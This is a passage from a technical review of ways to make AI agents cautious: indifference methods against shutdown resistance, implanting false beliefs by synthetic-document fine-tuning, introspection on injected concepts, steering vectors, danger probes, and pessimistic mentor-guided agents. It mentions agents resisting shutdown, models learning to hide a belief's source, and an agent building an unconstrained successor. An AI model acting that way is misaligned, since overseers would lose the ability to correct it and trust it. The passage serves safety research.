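| 30 | 4% | 11% |

With a penalty of 1.5 for destroying live data and 0.3 for each check, a risk-neutral agent checks only while its estimate of the danger is above 20%. It therefore stops between the tenth and twentieth checks, and after that it discovers live data only by destroying it. Checking lowers the estimate because each check supplies evidence, which an agent that refuses to touch the tables never gets. Language models may also update more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, as the agents with belief inertia did.

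The developer could make the agent certain that the company is risky. Evidence changes the odds by multiplying them, and the odds of the alternative would be zero, so the estimate would stay at 36% forever. This makes the agent's caution last, but the agent also ignores evidence that the danger has grown. If the company changed its systems and 60% of deletions now hit live data, the agent would still value a check at 0.54 when it was worth 0.90. The car that kept believing in a pedestrian behind a parked bus avoided this problem because its program let the belief weaken once the car could see behind the bus.

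### Acting as if an event could not happen

An agent can also keep accurate beliefs and plan as if they were different. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call one version of this effective disbelief. The designer picks an event Z whose probability the agent cannot affect. If Z happens, the agent receives a fixed reward c whatever it has done. Otherwise it receives its normal reward R. Its expected reward is

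P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected R if Z does not happen)

The agent can't change P(Z) or c, so it can only improve the last term. Its best policy is therefore the same as if it were convinced that Z is impossible. For example, an agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, even though it knows the coin is fair.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of the guests, corrects any mistakes and fines the robot 1 for each. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance.

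Now let Z be the event that the human does not check this guest. The robot still estimates that checks are rare, but it acts as if every guest will be checked. A guest who looks too young has a one in three chance of being an adult, so giving a wristband is worth 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3. Withholding it is worth 0, so the robot withholds it. Designers who want an agent to act as if a hazard were certain can choose the absence of the hazard as Z.

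Shutdown is one of the intended uses. An agent that expects to lose reward when someone switches it off has a reason to prevent this. If Z is the shutdown, the agent plans as if it will keep running and gains nothing by protecting itself. This works only if the agent cannot influence the shutdown. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running. If c, its reward after a shutdown, is 0, it gains by making a shutdown less likely, and if c is 20, it gains by provoking one. Z could be a random signal from hardware the agent cannot reach, but not a switch it can block. For a planned change of goals, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a different method, which compensates the agent when the change happens for the reward it would otherwise have expected.

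The main weakness, which the coin example also implies, is that an agent that will bet against Z at any odds takes no precautions for Z. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shutdown tonight, which would destroy unsaved work worth 100 units of utility, and saving the work uses up 1 unit. An ordinary agent saves the work, but one that believes the shutdown won't happen does not. The agent also has no reason to prefer one action over another once it learns that Z has happened, because every action then earns the same utility, c. If Z is the event that no job uses the tables, the database agent has no reason to finish its task after it checks and finds no job.

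*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) separates belief from planning more explicitly. The agent learns in one model of the world and plans in another, which the designers edit. There is always an edit that makes the agent indifferent to a chosen part of the world, but it is difficult to keep the agent useful. The crudest edit deletes everything that carries reward, which also removes the agent's reason to do the task.

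These methods leave the hazard estimate accurate, so the agent doesn't gradually become less cautious when nothing bad happens. But they require a reward or a planning model that designers can edit, and a trained language model may not have either in explicit form.

### Implanting a belief by training

Synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, changes what a language model believes by training it on invented documents. Anthropic first described the method on its research blog in 2025. A developer writes a detailed account of a world in which a false claim is true, and another model turns it into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with the model they used most often.

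Researchers sorted 24 false facts by plausibility. The last column of the table shows the results of a stricter test on a smaller model, in which they trained a probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges | Probe could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly | No |
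| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense only slightly lowered its belief in the more plausible false claims. Longer reasoning did not reliably lower belief either, and models switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

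Retrieved evidence had a much larger effect. Belief in the implanted fact fell sharply when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search that returned the false account swayed the original model similarly easily, so the effect reflects a general sensitivity to authoritative text. Slocum and colleagues warn that such evidence could undermine SDF in deployed agents. An agent that can search the company's logs may therefore lose an implanted belief about deletions much sooner than one that only talks to users.

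The researchers also tested situations in which answering as if the false fact were true would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending to believe the fact often dropped it, while the SDF model held on to technical falsehoods and false events much more often. A deeply implanted false belief about danger could therefore keep an agent from doing something useful even when the delay hurts someone.

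It would probably be easy to make a model believe that deletions often break jobs at a particular company, because nothing in its earlier training contradicts this. It would be harder to convince the model that deleting any temporary file destroys the disk.

### When an implanted belief does not affect actions

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but did not use it in later tasks. Documents closer to the task worked better. In the paper's example, a document stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on a model rewriting a web service, while one that discusses error handling in such rewrites might influence it. By the same logic, documents meant to make an agent careful with databases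 should describe retiring old tables rather than data loss in general.

Højmark and Scheurer also left out the ordinary web pages in some experiments, so that the fact would come up more readily. Slocum and colleagues had included these pages to keep the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. A belief in danger that comes up easily may therefore also come up where it isn't relevant. Højmark and Scheurer observed other side effects. gpt-oss-120b trailed off into gibberish in 2–10% of responses, and some SDF models did worse on general ability tests.

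Training a model on false facts can also change its other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs changed too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones did not always change.

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts, so it is awkward for adjusting an agent's caution day to day. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to believe whatever appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86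 after training on 10,000.

These beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary SDF when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger improved the results by rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag, but this may only have taught it to hide where the fact came from. To check for this, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's activations. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly at all in the trained models.

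The tag was less useful for changing behaviour. In preliminary tests with scenarios like the blackmail test, the researchers used it to change whether the model thought it was being evaluated. The tag did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

Tests may disagree partly because the concept of belief fits language models poorly. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that these models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. A developer who wants more caution should therefore measure the model's tendency to act carefully.

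### Whether models notice an injected concept

A model steered towards fear might notice the change in its own activations, even though there is no false document for it to find. To test this, experimenters usually tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts", add a concept vector in some trials, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections more often than the other models tested, and Claude's production models almost never reported one that wasn't there. Some versions trained mainly to be helpful had many false alarms.

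How often a model detects a concept depends heavily on the concept. Of the 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model detected 242 in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. A formula based only on the concept vectors explained 44% of the variation. A model's ability to notice one concept is therefore a poor guide to whether it would notice fear.

A model might also report an injection because steering makes it more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's tendency to answer "yes" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

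Larger models gave better evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B, which gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials without steering. With so few trials, the true rates could be several percent. Injection made "yes" less likely on the unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" can't explain the result. However, the paper found signs of a bias specific to the prompt at some layers. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

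Other experiments are designed to rule out simpler explanations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether the model can identify which of ten marked positions received the injection, so a habit of saying "yes" wouldn't produce correct answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injects a concept only while the model reads earlier text and ends the injection before the model writes anything, so the model can't infer the answer from odd wording in its own output.

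*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could recognise the signature of steering without any real awareness of its own states. This distinction matters little to a developer who relies on induced fear, because recognising the tampering could be enough for the model to discount it. But a model that knows only that something has changed, and guesses the wrong concept, wouldn't know which judgement to correct. These tests measured what the models reported, not whether they then resisted the injected concept.

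### How false warnings weaken true ones

Even if a false belief goes unnoticed today, the practice of implanting them could become known. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that AI systems already have good reason to distrust people, because people control much of what the systems see and remember, and routinely test them in made-up scenarios. Finnveden is mainly concerned with deals, such as paying an AI to reveal that its goals differ from its developers'. The AI has little reason to accept if the offer may be another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that the AI might suspect that someone has manipulated its assessment of the situation, which is what steering does.

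The same argument applies to warnings. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks are dangerous and the developer warns it about every dangerous task. If the developer never warns it about safe tasks, a task with a warning is certain to be dangerous. If the developer also warns it about 30% of the safe tasks, the probability of danger after a warning is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.27), or 27%. If every task carries a warning, the probability is 10%, the same as without one, and an agent that understands the policy should ignore the warning.

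Some evidence suggests that current models are less suspicious than this. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's description of SDF before implanting a false fact, and the model believed the fact as strongly as before. Labelling the training documents as false weakened only the least plausible beliefs. But these experiments didn't test whether the model still trusted later warnings that were true. More capable models may also more readily connect what they know about SDF with their own training.

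Finnveden wants developers to keep some forms of deception. For example, safety tests need staged temptations, and false information about weapons can make a model harder to misuse. One proposal is to reserve a phrase for honest communication. The developer would never lie to a model in a context that contains the phrase, and would by default block outside users from entering it. Adding the phrase to real warnings would keep them credible even if the model had seen many false ones.

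Another option is to tell the model that some of what it has learned about a subject is false, without specifying which parts. Finnveden considers the model uncertain rather than deceived in this case, and expects most of the benefit to remain. The drawback is that the model may then doubt everything else it learned the same way.

### A cautious starting estimate that is not a lie

A developer can start an agent with a high estimate of danger without deceiving it. A developer who has seen three deletions and no accidents has little basis for choosing between a risk of 10% and one of 36%, since three deletions in a row would be safe 73% of the time at a 10% risk and 26% of the time at a 36% risk. Starting the agent near 36% is honest if the developer presents the figure as provisional and lets evidence change it. In the earlier example, the agent's estimate reaches 11% after 30 checks, which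 is nearly correct.

A developer who knows that the risk is 10% can't honestly tell the agent that it is 36%. The honest argument for more checks is the size of the possible loss. The developer can explain this, or openly instruct the agent to plan as if the risk were 36%. Checks that find nothing wrong would not contradict that instruction, and the agent's forecasts could stay accurate.

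## Whether the effect carries over to unfamiliar situations

Developers build a hazard estimate from examples, but the agent will eventually meet a danger unlike any of them. Suppose the database agent learned caution from cases in which it deleted tables, and a user now asks it to rename one, which would also break the nightly job. The agent may not recognise that renaming is dangerous. A steering vector that raised its estimate for deletions may not raise it for renaming. Or the estimate may rise and the agent may rename the table anyway. Each failure would break the job, but the first calls for better recognition, the second for a better intervention, and the third for a stronger link between estimate and action.

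The tool-choice experiments showed that the link between estimate and action can fail in familiar settings too. It is unclear whether unfamiliarity weakens the link. In robots that forecast the future, reversing the forecast changed actions more in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. There is much more evidence on the other two failures.

### Danger without dangerous words

Language models increasingly plan tasks for household robots. Some instructions, such as igniting the curtain, are openly dangerous, but others are dangerous even though they contain no harmful word, such as microwaving an egg. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden activations reflect this second kind of danger. Of the 600 instructions they used from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, 300 were safe, 113 had openly dangerous wording, and 187 were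 dangerous only because of their physical consequences.

A probe trained on safe and openly dangerous instructions transferred poorly to physical dangers. On Qwen2.5-3B, it detected 89.4% of new openly dangerous instructions but only 19.8% of the physical dangers, with no false alarms. On three larger Qwen models, it detected about 32% of the physical dangers. A probe trained on physical dangers transferred better, detecting 68–85% of the openly dangerous instructions.

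The researchers then trained a probe called PRISM on both kinds of danger. They compared it with a judge, which was the same language model answering SAFE or UNSAFE.

| Model | PRISM: physical dangers caught | PRISM: false alarms | Judge: physical dangers caught | Judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3% | 13.7% | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% | 13.7% | 84.5% | 24.7% |
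| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.1% | 11.7% | 94.1% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 12.0% | 95.7% | 37.0% |

PRISM's overall accuracy was 86.2–87.7%. Its lower false-alarm rate may mostly reflect a stricter threshold for flagging danger. When the researchers lowered that threshold on the 3B model until PRISM raised as many false alarms as the judge, PRISM caught 91.4% of the physical dangers. Its lead over the judge could then be due to chance. The text filter Llama Guard 3-1B caught no dangers of either kind.

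SafeAgentBench was also a weak test of physical understanding, because a classifier that only weighed which words appeared caught 70.1% of the physical dangers. Wang and colleagues therefore built PhysicalJailbreakBench-2K, in which each instruction places an object somewhere and the danger depends on the combination of object and place. A metal fork is dangerous in a microwave but not in a drawer. Every object and every place appears in both safe and dangerous instructions, so individual words are almost useless for predicting danger, and the word classifier did no better than chance.

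On the 10,000 instructions from which the researchers drew the benchmark, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.905, where 0.5 is chance. But a control probe that learned arbitrary labels with no physical meaning reached 0.735 by memorising pairs of objects and places. When the test contained only new pairs, PRISM scored 0.718 and the control 0.398. The 0.718 is slightly inflated because the researchers had chosen the network layer using all the pairs. The next table compares the systems on the benchmark's 2,000 instructions, with PRISM again tested on pairs it had not seen.

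| System | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM on Qwen2.5-3B | 31.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 13.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B as judge | 3.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 6.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 72.3% | 28.0% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 8.9% | 84.3% |

These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.88 for PRISM and 0.72 for the 72B judge, so they differ more in how readily they flag danger than in how well they detect it. PRISM also had the advantage of being trained on other instructions from the same collection. Even so, a 3B model's activations contain some information about unfamiliar physical dangers. But PRISM's only input is the instruction, so it can't account for the surroundings, such as what is already in the microwave.

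### Harm directions that respond to words

The same problem with wording affects harm directions. Maruyama and Pace studied it in Olmo 3 7B, a language model with public copies from many stages of its training. They used 39 of these copies to compute separate directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations.

On new requests from the same collections, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more, even in a copy from the very start of training. A network that has learned almost nothing can't recognise harm, so the directions were probably responding to particular words. When another model rewrote the test requests with different vocabulary, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the early copies. The finished model still scored well, which suggests it had learned something closer to the meaning.

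Switching to a different dataset did not always remove the shortcut, since some copies of the network saved early in training still scored surprisingly well on the new harmful requests. The most informative test used pairs of requests with the same structure, in which only the harmful content had been replaced. The untrained network scored between about 0.5 and 0.7 on this test, and copies saved later in training scored higher. When the harmless requests were also rephrased, early scores rose again, apparently because the harmful and harmless requests now differed in style.

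The seven directions were related but never merged into one. The privacy direction stayed furthest from the general harm direction throughout training. Steering with a general harm vector might therefore raise the agent's estimate of danger less for a leak of personal data than for violence, but Maruyama and Pace report no steering results for separate kinds of harm.

One experiment tested whether the directions could steer the finished model, using a mix of harmful and harmless questions, about 32% of which it normally refused. Adding a direction from late in training could push refusals close to 100%, so the model also refused harmless questions. Subtracting it lowered refusals only modestly. Directions from the earliest copies of the model produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusals. Because the experiment counted refusals on familiar kinds of question, it doesn't show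 whether the model's estimate of harm changed or whether the effect carries over to unfamiliar situations.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery and willingness to be corrected. In several sets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour, since a model could be easier to steer towards an answer labelled A than one labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels.

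The vectors were also tested on prompts with added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but the average effect was weaker. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. That is a problem for inducing caution, because a developer most needs the vector when the agent would otherwise be reckless.

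Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, confirmed the reversals on Llama 2. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The researchers traced this variation to how well the training examples agree. Suppose two pairs of examples differ by (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average, (4, 0), points roughly the same way as both. If the differences are instead (1, 5) and (1, −5), the average is (1, 0), which is almost at a right angle to each, so steering along it would barely move either example in its own direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that no single direction can represent many behaviours well.

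A developer can partly predict which vectors will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used the ratio

separation = (distance between the two averages)² / (variance within the two groups)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering moved the answers. In an artificial dataset where the true direction was known, the computed vector was usually close to that direction when the ratio was high. But each test used questions from the same dataset as the vector, so the ratio may be of little use for predicting how steering works on unfamiliar inputs. A direction that separates inputs well may also fail to steer the model. The direction from Olmo's untrained copy separated harmful from harmless requests well in later copies but could not reliably steer the finished model.

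Side effects may also appear only when conditions change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to reduce unnecessary refusals and answers that contradict their source material. The models largely kept their fluency, other abilities and related safety behaviour in ordinary tests, but the safety behaviour consistently suffered under changed conditions. These interventions weren't meant to induce caution, but a developer who tested a fear vector only on familiar tasks could miss the same kind of damage.

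### Steering only when the input calls for it

Constant steering also affects inputs that don't need it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that sets the strength separately for each token:

new activation = (1 − h) × original activation + h × steered activation

The gate h is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation belongs to unwanted text. At h = 0.9 the activation moves 90% of the way to its steered position, and at h = 0.05 it hardly moves. The classifier trains on only 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences.

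The researchers tested the gate on toxic language, using prompts from a different dataset and limiting the steering strength so that general ability fell only slightly. Ordinary steering along a difference of averages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding the gate lowered it to 9.8%, because the system could steer more strongly on toxic text without affecting other text. On Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 18.5% to 4.5% without the gate and to 3.5% with it. On Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier method called CAST, which switches steering on or off, reached 11.1%, a better result than the gate achieved with either of two other steering methods.

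If the classifier learns nothing useful, its output h stays near 0.5 and the system behaves like weaker constant steering. A new kind of hazard is more worrying, because the classifier might score it as safe with high confidence. If the classifier missed the same hazards as the probe for openly dangerous wording, the steering would be almost off for most physical dangers. The agent would then fail to recognise the danger and also lose the steering that might have made it careful.

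### Planning for the worst plausible world

Another approach is to treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, so that nobody has to list the hazards. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that holds many models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

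Suppose the database agent has three models of its company, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Deleting the tables at once is worth 1, 0.9 and 0 in the three models, and checking first is worth 0.7 in all of them. With β = 0.9, the agent considers only the first two models. The worst result of deleting is then 0.9, which is above the 0.7 for checking, so it deletes. With β = 0.96, it must also consider the third model, which lowers the worst result of deleting to 0, so it checks first.

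Pure pessimism would leave the agent stuck, like the agent on the island that learned to avoid everything. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose an action for it. The agent lets the mentor choose when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of all the company's prices. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

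1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model. The factor c compares this with the initial probability of a trap model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models predict the same observations as long as E hasn't happened, so experience can't make the trap model less plausible relative to the true one. An inflated belief about deletions fades after enough uneventful checks, but this fear doesn't.

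The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, that real rewards stay above a small positive minimum, and that a program can detect E within set limits on time and memory. The guarantee applies to a catastrophe only if the mentor never causes one.

In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help, but the theory doesn't limit how long this takes. Exact calculation is feasible only with very simple sets of models. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails at random and heads gives more reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

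### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an agent that maximises average reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs also allow a reward as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards in familiar situations, by its beliefs, trying something new risks a large loss for a small gain.

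Whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L forever, its value is at most

1 − (L + 1) × q

With L = 199, a 1% chance of this outcome is enough to trigger the handover. With L = 1,999, 0.1% is enough.

A moment counts as novel if a short program could read the agent's history and stop exactly there. For example, "stop the first time a table of prices disappears" is a short instruction, but stopping at one particular routine check among thousands usually takes a longer one, because the program has to specify which check. The agent initially favours simple models, so it gives more weight to a disaster that begins at a new event that is easy to describe.

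The safety guarantee again concerns events that have not happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. The designer never has to write the description, but L must be large enough for the events that matter.

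The agent also hands over to a mentor at random, to learn strategies that it would be too cautious to try. In the version covered by the performance theorem, the chance of starting such a period at step t is t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln(t) / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the chance after a million steps is 1% and a period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions. After a billion steps, they would choose about a quarter. Their share eventually approaches zero, and the agent does about as well as its best mentor or better at almost every step. However, a human mentor could have to keep choosing many of the actions for a very long time.

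The theorems assume that the true environment is computable and never gives a negative reward. The safety result is useful only if the mentors avoid the disaster themselves. The exact agent can't be computed, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether the balance between safety and performance suits real tasks. Because the agent avoids good novelty as well as bad, it might never achieve a goal that is simple to describe but beyond every mentor's ability. It might also build a successor that lacks its safety constraints, and a mentor could be unable to stop this.

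Both designs combine a belief with a limit on what the agent does. Pessimism changes how the agent values its options, while the handover replaces the agent's choice with the mentor's.

### Which estimates fail safe

A hazard estimate fails safe if it rises when the agent lacks evidence. The two pessimistic agents have this property, as do a driving planner that treats the space behind a bus as possibly occupied and fear signals that include the world model's uncertainty. The planner is easier to rely on because the car can work out which areas its sensors don't cover. A network's uncertainty measure can be low in an unfamiliar situation, and then the fear signal stays low too.

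Classifiers trained on known hazards can miss others without any visible sign of failure. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe for openly dangerous wording missed four fifths of the physical dangers but raised no false alarms, so an operator who saw only its results on safe tasks would have had no reason to doubt it. A frozen steps-to-cost model helped a robot on a related task, but it could also miss a hazard it had never learned without alerting the operator. Constant steering doesn't depend on recognising the hazard, but it also gives no warning when it pushes an input the wrong way.

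The language-model judges, by contrast, missed few dangers on PhysicalJailbreakBench-2K but flagged 71–89% of the safe instructions. An operator who gets that many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

The agent also needs a safe action to take when its estimate of danger is high. The database agent can leave the tables alone and ask someone, but stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous, and an insulin pump can harm a patient by giving too little insulin as well as too much. The mentor in Golden Handcuffs must have a safe action available whenever the agent hands over control, though it doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.
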